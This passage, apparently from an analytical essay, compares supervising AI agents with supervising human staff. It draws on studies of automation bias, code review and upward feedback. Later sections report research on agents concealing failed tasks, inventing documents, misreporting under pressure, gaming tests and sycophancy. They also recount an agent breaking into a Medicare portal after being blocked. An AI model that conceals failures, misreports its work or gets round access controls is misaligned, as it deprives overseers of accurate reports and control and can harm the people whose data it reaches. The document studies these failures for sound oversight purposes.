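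One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to make a very small change, such as altering a font size, but first spent "quite a bit of time" working out the code because an agent had written it. The interviewed developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the program. Some found that an agent rarely recovered when they redirected it halfway through a task. They preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, which left them with another new version to understand.

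Most of these developers hardly watched their agents at work. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was manageable because the developers had divided their work into small tasks that an agent finished quickly. A supervisor who wants fewer interruptions has to hand over larger tasks, and then has more to catch up on at the end.

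### Experts who follow wrong advice

A supervisor can have the skill and information needed to catch a mistake and still approve it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, tested this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 breast X-rays and sorted them into the standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

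When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all three experience levels chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 45% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion, although they could see the whole image. How much of this was deference depends on how well the same radiologists would have read the same images without a suggestion.

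One reason may be anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Supervisors of agents nearly always see the agent's answer first. Many agents also stop repeatedly to ask for permission, a problem the radiologists did not face. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". An answer's appearance can also mislead people. In other studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate.

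### How developers check their agents' work

How carefully developers check depends partly on what is at stake. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed reads and approves every line of code that will join a larger system, because coworkers make decisions that rely on someone knowing exactly how it works. Another is happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. Between these extremes, Dhanorkar and colleagues found four common shortcuts, none of which would catch the billing program's double refund.

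| Shortcut | What it assumes | Why it misses the double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent did what it planned | "Refund the unused days" is a perfectly good plan |
| Judge the code by its test results | The tests cover everything important | The only test sends a single cancellation |
| Skim the code and the agent's summary | A serious error would stand out | The fault is a missing check, so no line looks odd |
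| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar field | The agent knows the field better | A newcomer to payments doesn't know that apps resend requests |

Trusting the plan makes some sense, since a misunderstanding is easier to correct before the agent starts. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also describes developers who put most of their effort into planning so that they would have less to check afterwards. Some had several agents work on the plan and used the agents' disagreements to find its weak points. But an agent can depart from a good plan. One developer in that study called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

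The fourth shortcut shows most clearly the limits of attention without expertise. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and told the interviewers, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer reviewed the code carefully but could not have recognised many of the mistakes that an experienced Go programmer would look for. Another developer gives the same request to two different agents and feels more confident when their answers agree. Comparing the answers can expose a slip by one agent, but it does not help if both lack the same knowledge.

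Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that agents will always produce too much for anyone to check completely, so supervisors who take shortcuts are settling for good enough out of necessity, not laziness. This is a reasonable defence of shortcuts in general, but whether these four are good enough depends on how many errors they miss, which interviews cannot measure. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when most participants were delegating fairly small tasks. With longer tasks, supervisors would probably be more tempted to use shortcuts, and a missed error would probably do more damage.

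### More code than people can read

The amount of code to check has grown very quickly for some developers. One told Lyu and colleagues (2026, cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*) that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. If we assume a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, 15,000 lines would take her 37.5 hours, about a full working week. Another participant described a growing queue of changes because agents wrote code faster than people could review it.

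In software, a proposed change usually arrives as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, send back or accept. In Chen and Stratton's company records, discussed earlier, reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code written by people.

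But these figures cover only changes that somebody reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects on GitHub, where many programmers share their code, and found that most of the AI-written ones got no review. The reviews they did get came mostly from other AI agents. People who took part were often giving instructions to an agent rather than assessing the code themselves. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI closed without an explicit review. Surprisingly, developers with little responsibility for a project's code got these requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did. They may have been handling easier jobs.

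*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often a person other than the author formally reviewed code changes in public AI research and development projects. For changes with no trace of AI, the rate stayed at about 80%. For changes with such traces, it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for most of it. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had coding agents, to below 30%.

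These counts don't measure how well people checked the code. A developer may read her agent's work carefully before she submits it, which GitHub doesn't record, and a colleague may record a formal review after only a glance. Many AI-written changes also leave no trace of AI, so the comparison group includes some of them. The figures do show that where agents do the most, a second person often doesn't look at the change, though this is a common safeguard in software.

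### When the AI has a job title

Reviewers may also check the same work differently depending on who they think produced it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with managers in human resources and finance in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents, in which the researchers had planted errors. The researchers randomly split the managers into three equal groups and gave them identical documents, but told each group something different about who had drafted them. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

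The label made no statistically significant difference among the 813 managers in the main analysis. These managers review such documents as part of their job, but under time pressure they found on average about 41% of the errors when the label was "AI tool".

The label did matter to managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, which 23% of respondents in the wider survey said theirs did. These managers found about 37% of the errors when they thought a tool had drafted the documents, but about seven percentage points fewer when they thought ALEX-3 had. A combined score, which also penalises false alarms, fell from 0.44 by about 0.07, or 16%. They also took less responsibility for documents they attributed to ALEX-3. When dividing 100 points of responsibility, they gave themselves about nine fewer and the AI about eight more.

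In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the effect by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. People blame themselves for mistakes they make in a spreadsheet, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to blame Steve. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass gives a similar example from a manager whose organisation had named an agent Kevin. When something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. But the label "human employee" did not lead to a similar fall in the number of errors found, so the explanation cannot just be that managers check a subordinate's work less carefully than their own.

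When managers in this group thought ALEX-3 had written the documents, the share who asked for another reviewer also rose by 22 percentage points, from 50%, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. Wiles and colleagues see this as passing on the checking. It was also often the right decision, because the experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had found fewer than half of the errors, which most had. By that standard, the managers who saw the "AI employee" label made better decisions about when to ask for help.

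The subgroup result needs a replication before anyone relies on it. If the 23% share held among those who completed the experiment, only about 60 people in this group saw each label. Firms that put AI on their charts also differ from other firms in size and industry, although Wiles and colleagues checked several such differences and found none that produced the same pattern. Popular accounts have made the finding sound broader than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by some of the same researchers, reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 found 18% fewer errors, but omits that the effect appeared only in firms that already had AI agents on their charts.

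## What do supervisors learn from the people who work for them?

If the manager gave the billing job to a programmer instead of an AI agent, she would learn a good deal as well as getting a program. He might ask whether a month means 30 days or the actual number of days, and she would realise that her instruction was vague. He might object to the whole plan because some customers will subscribe for two days, take what they want and leave. Partway through, he might warn her that the old invoices contain dates nobody can explain and that he will finish late. If he had worked in payments, he might also ask what should happen when a cancellation arrives twice.

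Upward feedback is what a supervisor learns in these ways from the people who do the work. Some of it is about how she supervises. If the programmer complains that she changes the requirements every day, or if three people leave her team in a year, she has a reason to look at how she manages. Most upward feedback reaches her without any formal system. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it raises her chance of being informed, which helps her keep real authority over the work.

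### Garicano's model of questions

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano treats work as a stream of problems, some common and some rare. Learning to solve a problem takes time, and so does helping someone else with one. Teaching every worker to solve everything would be wasteful, so in an efficient firm workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a manager who has learned to solve rarer ones. She passes any she can't solve to the next level.

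Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and cannot solve a share *p* of them, and each question takes up a fraction *h* of the manager's day. If she spends the whole day on questions, the number of workers she can support is

*n = 1 / (p·h)*

If each worker handles one problem a day and a question takes a tenth of the supervisor's day, she can support 20 workers who get stuck on half of their problems. If training leaves them stuck on only one problem in ten, she can support 100. She answers ten questions a day in both cases, but the better-trained workers ask about rarer problems, and she hears from each of them about once every ten days instead of every other day.

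Garicano wanted to explain why firms have layers of managers. In his model, managers acquire knowledge at a cost and never forget it, so the idea that they might also learn from workers' questions is an addition to the model. If six of today's ten questions are about the same discount rule, the rule is probably badly written. The questions also give the manager regular practice at the hardest part of the work, practice that Bainbridge thought automation takes away. But they give her a lopsided picture, because she doesn't hear about the problems workers solved themselves.

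Workers might stop asking their manager questions because they can now solve every problem. Workers or AI agents might also stop asking because they guess when they don't know the answer. The manager loses practice in both cases, but in the second, customers also receive the mistakes. She can't tell which has happened from the lack of questions alone. Garicano's model leaves out the second case because its workers always recognise a problem they can't solve.

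Research on firms gives the model some support. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of work in this tradition, report that the few empirical studies done by then had confirmed many of its main implications. But this research mostly concerns topics such as wages, productivity and trade, and does not establish that managers get better at their jobs by answering questions.

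### Pay that rewards agreement

Workers also give their supervisors estimates and opinions. In many jobs nobody can measure the quality of these objectively, so a firm that wants to encourage effort relies on the supervisor's judgment of the work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that this gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

Suppose the billing manager asks a programmer how many customers the company lost last year because of billing mistakes. Nobody will know the true number. Her own estimate is typically off by 40 customers, while his is typically off by 20 if he studies the records and by 60 if he guesses. She can't see how hard he works, so she compares his figure with hers and deducts from his pay ten cents times the square of the difference.

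| What the programmer does | Average deduction from his pay | Typical error in her final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the records and reports what he finds | $200 | 18 customers |
| Guesses and reports his guess | $520 | 33 customers |
| Finds out her estimate and repeats it | $0 | 40 customers |

(These invented figures assume that his errors and hers are independent, and that she combines the two estimates in the best way.)

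The scheme works as long as he doesn't know what she thinks. Her estimate is rough but more likely to be near the truth than far from it, so studying the records saves him $320 on average. Now suppose he learns that she thinks the number is 250, and his own careful answer is 300. Reporting 300 would cost him $250, but it would be very useful to her. His typical error is half of hers, so she should give his figure four times the weight of her own and settle on 290. If he reports 250 instead, she learns nothing, and she may become more confident because he seems to have studied the records and agreed with her.

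If a worker has only heard a rumour about his supervisor's opinion, he earns the most by reporting something between the rumour and his own finding. She can't fully correct for this because she doesn't know what he heard.

Prendergast finds that a firm may do better without incentive pay. Workers then put in somewhat less effort, but they have less reason to distort what they report. The pressure to conform is also likely to make firms centralise more decisions.

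In *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the model doesn't fit how bosses with yes-men behave. He argues that a boss who wanted independent estimates would hide her own for as long as possible, but these bosses usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that a boss's own superiors will think less of her if her staff disagree with her. He offers no data for this, but if he is right, some supervisors don't want the information their subordinates could give them.

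An adviser who wants almost the same thing as his boss can also slant his advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a boss who may reject them all. He shares her preferences except that he gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting everything. Under some conditions, he recommends a project that looks better to her even when another would be better for both of them. A programmer might think the company should rebuild its billing database, expect the manager to refuse, and recommend a new payment page instead.

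### Why people keep quiet

In Garicano's model, a worker doesn't suffer for passing a problem up, but real workers may worry about how it looks. Backus and Little (2018) point out that incompetent experts are more likely not to know an answer, so an expert who says "I don't know" damages his reputation. In their model, checking his claims afterwards is never enough to make him admit ignorance, even though being wrong also hurts his reputation. He may admit it if the person he advises can find out how hard the question was. This is another reason for a supervisor to know the field, since she is then less likely to think an employee is incompetent when the question was hard.

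Interviews suggest that people often hide concerns from their bosses, as well as gaps in their own knowledge. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 34 said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. A common reason was the fear of being seen as a troublemaker or a complainer. The sample is small, and a single occasion was enough to be counted among the 34, so the study gives little indication of how much bad news fails to reach supervisors.

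In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing teams and found that the better-led ones had higher rates of detected drug errors, though she had expected them to make fewer. She concluded that nurses on these teams were more willing to report and discuss their mistakes. She studied only eight units, but her explanation suggests that supervisors can't safely take a lack of bad news as a good sign.

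A manager with a human team can therefore be badly informed too. When a firm replaces the team with AI agents, it loses the feedback that the team members actually gave, which may have covered much less than they knew.

### Workers who rated their managers

A firm can try to overcome this silence by collecting workers' opinions anonymously. Cai and Wang (2020), in *Improving Management through Worker Evaluations*, tested this at a Chinese car plant with 76 production teams and 1,251 workers. In a randomly chosen half of the teams, workers rated their manager every month on organisation, adaptability, fairness, openness to suggestions and empathy. A member of the research team collected the forms while the manager was out of the room, and each production team's overall scores were posted on its notice board. The procedure took less than ten minutes a month.

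The ratings continued for eight months. For the first six, they made up 20% of the manager's performance score, which affected his bonus and his chances of promotion. In the other teams, the firm continued to judge managers only by measures such as whether they met production targets.

Workers who rated their managers were 6.2 percentage points less likely to leave the firm between the surveys before and after the trial. That is a large effect, since only 10.7% of all the workers surveyed left. Their teams' performance scores, which run from 0 to 100, were 2.2 points higher than those of the other teams, which averaged 97. Yet the individual workers who stayed did not become more productive. Cai and Wang attribute the teams' higher scores to losing fewer people, because new workers perform poorly for their first few months and need a lot of training.

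The managers seem to have treated people better. Workers in the rated teams reported more encouragement and empathy and less criticism, but they did not find their managers any fairer. They also rated their lives 0.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

The effect of the ratings on pay probably doesn't fully explain why the managers behaved better. The improvement in team performance continued after the ratings stopped counting towards the score, and even after workers stopped giving them. Many managers also seem not to have noticed that their pay had depended on the ratings.

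Another possibility is that workers were happier simply because someone had asked for their opinion. To examine this, Cai and Wang checked who still remembered the ratings a few months later. Teams whose managers remembered them scored five points higher than other rated teams, while whether the workers remembered them made no difference. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the study did not randomise who remembered the ratings, and attentive managers may both remember more and run better teams. *Improving Management Through Worker Evaluations* (Cai and Wang, 2023), the published version of the study, attributes the effects to learning by the managers.

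The change in the managers may have lasted. People who joined the rated teams after the trial, and never rated anyone, reported more encouragement and empathy than new workers in other teams. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Workers Should Evaluate Their Managers*, Wang calls this "a real shift in the norms in the workplace". Such newcomers numbered only 69 in total, so the claim needs more evidence. The firm was convinced enough to extend the ratings to all its plants, which had almost 20,000 workers.

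### Small effects on average

Feedback from subordinates usually changes managers less than this trial might suggest. In *Does Performance Improve Following Multisource Feedback?* (2005), Smither, London and Reilly pooled 24 studies that followed people after they had received ratings from subordinates, colleagues or bosses. Managers' ratings from their subordinates rose by about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a manager from the middle of the ranking to ahead of about 56% of managers.

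These studies measured whether later ratings improved, whereas Cai and Wang also had the firm's records of departures and output. A small change in a manager's behavior could still matter if it persuades a few people to stay. But the average result is a good reason not to expect much from giving managers a sheet of ratings.

Some managers gain much more than others. In a thesis, Baldwin (2012) followed 5,128 people through four rounds of feedback over three years and found even weaker average improvement than Smither and his co-authors had. Novices and people who started with poor ratings improved the most. Poor ratings tend to rise anyway, because some of them were partly bad luck. *A Five-Year Study of Upward Feedback* (Walker and Smither, 1999) took account of this for 252 managers, and those who started with poor or moderate ratings still improved more than chance would explain.

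Walker and Smither found that managers who met their subordinates to discuss their ratings from them improved more than those who did not. The same manager also improved more in years when he held such a discussion than in years when he didn't, which makes it less likely that the meetings were just a habit of better managers. A manager can see from a low score for "organisation" that something is wrong, but he probably has to ask people what it is.

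### Supervisors who could do the job themselves

A supervisor's knowledge of the work also affects the people under her. Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017) report in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* that a boss's technical competence predicts job satisfaction better than anything else they measured in surveys of American and British workers. One question in the British survey was "Could your supervisor do your job if you were away?"

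An American survey from 1990 used a cruder measure, whether the boss had risen through the ranks or had started or owned the company. It is crude partly because a boss can own a company without understanding its work. Among about 6,000 young workers, those with such a boss were 0.047 points more satisfied on a four-point scale, after adjusting for pay, education and other differences. That is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and about a third of the difference associated with having a public-sector job.

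Questions about a supervisor's competence have a different weakness, because people who enjoy their work may think more highly of their boss. Artz and colleagues also followed American workers over several years. When someone stayed in the same job at the same workplace and the supervisor's rated competence rose, the worker's satisfaction tended to rise too. This can't be explained by cheerful people simply giving everything higher marks. But a good year could still have made both the job and the boss seem better, and Artz and colleagues call their findings correlational.

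Artz and colleagues suggest that expertise helps a supervisor and a worker to cooperate. A supervisor who knows little about the work can see what a worker does but not why, so each reacts to the other. If a programmer spends two days on tests, he may look slow to a supervisor who doesn't know why, so she hurries him, and he learns to skip the tests. A supervisor who understands the work could agree on a better arrangement with him. Artz and colleagues say that they cannot test this explanation with their data.

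They also did not measure whether competent supervisors catch more errors. But their findings suggest one way a supervisor might discover that she no longer knows the work well. Dissatisfied workers are more likely to quit, so her team may start to complain or leave.

### Supervision without human subordinates

None of these researchers measured the effect of taking upward feedback away from a supervisor. Cai and Wang added monthly ratings in a plant where managers already met their workers every day, so even managers in the comparison teams could hear questions and complaints and see who left. A supervisor who works only with AI agents may hear much less than they did, and we can't tell from a trial of extra feedback how much worse she would do.

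The improvement in the car plant's output also came mainly from keeping workers. AI agents don't resign because of a bad manager, so a firm that uses them avoids the cost of turnover. But the firm also loses a warning about bad managers, because nobody asks to move to another team when the billing manager starts giving confused instructions.

The car plant's managers mostly learned how to treat people. For a supervisor who has to check AI work, it matters more whether hearing a programmer's questions and objections would have helped her find the mistakes. Garicano's model and Bainbridge's argument together give good reason to think it would, but none of the studies here measured this.

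The billing manager would still hear from other people, including her customers. But customers complain after receiving a wrong invoice, while a programmer could have asked how long a month is before writing any code.

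## Do AI agents tell their supervisors what they need to know?

An AI agent could also ask the billing manager how long a month is. It can question an instruction, object to a plan or admit that part of a job has failed. Current agents ask questions fairly often, but there is much less evidence that they object, and in tests they often present failed work as finished.

### Questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best figures on agents' questions. Much of the study concerns Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Each turn starts with a user's instruction and ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest, roughly one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn.

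In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Good workers in Garicano's model also pass hard problems to the level above them. The table shows the most common reasons Claude stopped and the most common reasons users interrupted it.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
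|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
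| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A manager can learn from most of these stops. If the agent offers her two ways to calculate a refund, for example, she learns there was a decision to make. But users most often interrupted because they had information that the agent lacked or had got wrong. In those cases the agent had carried on, and a person had to notice the problem. The study can't count the questions an agent should have asked when nobody noticed, such as the one about the length of a month.

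Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the reasons itself, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code requests permission for each action, but users can turn these requests off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned them off in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

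This is plausible, because someone who approves each step can redirect the agent without interrupting it. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the figures don't show how closely anyone watched the uninterrupted turns. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have trusted the agent from the start. Users who turn off permission requests lose one of the ways the agent tells them what it is about to do.

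Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore mean the agent needs less help. Among outside customers, however, people were involved in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic sells these agents, and it uses the study to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

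### Objections

None of the common reasons for stopping is an objection. An agent that offers a choice of approaches still accepts the manager's aim, whereas the programmer in the earlier example told her that customers would subscribe for two days and leave. Anthropic's list isn't exhaustive, so Claude may occasionally have stopped to object. It may also have raised objections without stopping work.

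One reason to expect few objections is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even against the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models endorsed users more often than people judging the same situations did, yet users preferred and trusted these models more than less agreeable ones. They also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality. Users tended to rate those conversations favourably. Both studies examined chatbot conversations, so they don't show how often an agent would accept a bad business plan.

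*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents at work, using pairs of tasks with identical facts. One version of each task was neutral, and the other gave the agent a reason or an opportunity to misreport. In some pairs, the reason was that reporting honestly conflicted with something else the agent's employer wanted. For example, a department might want to keep its original conclusion about a claim without reopening the review, despite evidence against it. Where agents had to use tools and report the results, adding a conflict made all nine models misreport more often.

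An AI model that agrees with its supervisor resembles Prendergast's yes-man, except that the yes-man agrees for money, while the model may agree because its training rewarded answers that people liked. In both cases, the supervisor learns less from the reply if she states her opinion first.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, note that most researchers have studied AI teammates in laboratories, games or short invented tasks. Their study examined Team Agent, a system built by Google researchers that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. Once every team member had consented to its presence, it could post in the team's group chat without being asked. For example, it could warn a team when a project departed from earlier design decisions, or suggest that people take a derailed discussion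 elsewhere.

The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. Team Agent disrupted the teams' work because it had trouble with their unwritten habits. Users were less willing to accept its initiatives when they thought their own control was at risk, and they felt it should earn independence gradually. An agent that objects can therefore meet some of the same resistance as an outspoken new employee. The interviews explored how people reacted and did not test whether the agent's warnings were correct or improved any decisions. Some of Team Agent's developers also co-wrote the study, although separate researchers conducted and analysed the interviews.

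### Reports of failure

A supervisor most needs to hear from an agent when it couldn't do what she asked. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 would report such failures. Each of its 200 ordinary office tasks, in fields including medicine, law and economics, had an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a file that didn't contain the answer. The instructions did not encourage the agents to lie. An honest agent only had to report the problem, or at least disclose where its answer came from.

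The agents often didn't report problems with their tasks. When the tool for reading a file was broken, they concealed this in 62.5% of tasks on average. When the file opened but lacked the necessary information, they answered without saying so in 76% of tasks. When they had to download a document that didn't exist, they invented one and presented it as real in 45% of tasks.

Guo and colleagues call this "agentic upward deception", which they define as an agent's final report making a task look successful when the record of its actions shows that it failed. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and the cause makes little difference to a supervisor who reads only the final report. Guo and colleagues think that training pushes models to produce answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents treat an error message as a minor problem to work around.

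Ordinary instructions about format can make concealment more common. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list. When the researchers removed that requirement for three of the models, concealment fell from 95% to 72.5% in one and from 87.5% to about 50% in the other two. A company that wants tidy output may specify a form that leaves the agent no place to report that a file wouldn't open.

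Xu and colleagues used more recent models. They counted an agent as deceptive if it misrepresented facts it had in front of it or, in coding tasks, exploited the tests to make its work look successful. The table gives the average rates for their nine models.

| Kind of task | Neutral version | Version with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
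| Long jobs in which the facts change | 31% | 87% |

In the neutral version, these agents misreported the results of tool use much less often than those in the earlier study. Newer models may be more honest about simple failures, but the comparison is weak because the two studies used different tasks and criteria. The averages also hide large differences between models. On long jobs, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported in 1.5% of neutral tasks and 48% of those with an inducement, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 58% and 83%. A firm that tested GPT-5.6 Sol only under neutral conditions would have underestimated how often it misreports when it has an inducement to do so.

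Many of the inducements Xu and colleagues used were ordinary, such as a deadline or a ranking. Claude Opus 5 misreported in 58.7% of tasks with one inducement. When a task combined four, the rate fell to 19.3%, mainly because the model refused the task more often. It seems to have recognised manipulation when it was obvious, but not when one inducement on its own looked like normal work.

They suggest that the rates were lowest for coding because tests expose false claims about code. With inducements, the rate was above 70% in medicine, law and finance, where a checker might have to reconstruct the evidence step by step. Agents' reports were therefore least reliable in the fields where supervisors would find them hardest to check.

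Neither team gave the same tasks to human employees, so the results don't show that agents conceal more than people do. Both teams also relied on AI models to judge the reports. In Xu and colleagues' study, the models' judgments matched those of human volunteers 97% of the time in a sample of 100.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

While testing an unreleased agent in June 2026, OpenAI asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using documents that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

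Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the portal had blocked some of the agent's requests. A human researcher whose requests were blocked would normally tell her manager that the figures weren't available. The manager could then ask the agency for access or do without the data. OpenAI had no chance to make that decision because the agent found a way around the block.

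OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in only in August. After its agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched its records of what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Finding it could have taken this long even if the agent hid nothing, because nobody could have read more than a tiny fraction of those runs.

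OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and ministers called the impact "relatively minor". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

People were slow to pass on the news too. OpenAI waited another four weeks before telling the agency that runs Medicare, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the message to an email address for tips from the public, where the agency's staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

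But Australian politicians could question OpenAI's managers about their delay in notifying those affected by breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and monitor its models more closely during training.

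### Judgments of the supervision

Agents give their supervisors very little feedback on how they supervise. When Claude stops to ask about a vague request, the user can infer that her instructions were poor, and a manager could count how often this happens. Team Agent could also comment on how people communicated with each other. But an agent will normally carry out the tenth contradictory instruction as readily as the first, and if it starts each job afresh, it may not remember the earlier ones.

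The billing manager could ask an agent to rate her instructions. Because agents can be sycophantic, she should probably give more weight to its criticism than to its praise. But only she would see the rating. In the car plant that Cai and Wang studied, the workers' ratings of their manager went up on a notice board and counted towards the manager's bonus. If a supervisor of agents is confusing or careless, her own boss may not find out until the work goes wrong.

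### What agents offer that employees don't

In some ways, a supervisor should find it easier to get the truth from an agent than from an employee. Employees often keep quiet because speaking up could damage their careers, and an agent has no career to protect. The supervisor can ask an agent the same question five times, or ask what it left out, without offending anyone. She can also tell it to raise objections. A supervisor who does this might learn more from her agents than another supervisor learns from a team that is afraid to speak up.

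Some evidence suggests that such orders work. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report anything abnormal, the rate of concealment fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. But a supervisor would still miss many failures at these rates, and the experiment tested whether models report failures, not whether they would object to a bad plan. An agent told to object may also raise so many minor points that its supervisor overlooks the serious one, as happened with the AI reviewers of the two research papers.

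An AI agent has no career to advance or protect, but the prospect of reward or punishment can still lead it to misreport, as it might an employee. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, an editor warns the agent that missing a deadline will mean failure and possible replacement. Such pressure made all nine models misreport more when using tools, although for most of them it had less effect than any other inducement. The prospect of a reward had the largest effect on eight of the nine.

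An agent's best advantage over a human employee may be that its actions are logged. A log let OpenAI find out in August what its agent had done one morning in June, and few employers have similar records for their staff. In Guo and colleagues' tests, some logs showed that the agent had searched for a drug dose, noted that it had found none and then reported a specific dose. Anyone without medical training would have seen the contradiction by comparing the log with the report.

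However, a log only helps if somebody reads it or searches it for the right thing. The agent's written reasoning is also less reliable than the list of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect what led the agent to act.

### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe how agents' reports might also get worse over time because of how supervisors respond to them. A supervisor who is tired, or has lost track of the work, approves a report because it reads well. The developer records her approval as a success and uses it to train the next version of the agent. That version writes more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. She checks even less, and her approvals become an even worse guide to the quality of the work.

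This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval as a substitute for correct work and approval doesn't always match correctness. Suppose an agent has a doubt about its work and can either state it or leave it out. These invented figures show how often supervisors would approve each report.

| Supervisor | Approves if the report states the doubt | Approves if the report omits it |
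|---|---|---|
| Alert | 70% | 50% |
| Tired | 60% | 90% |

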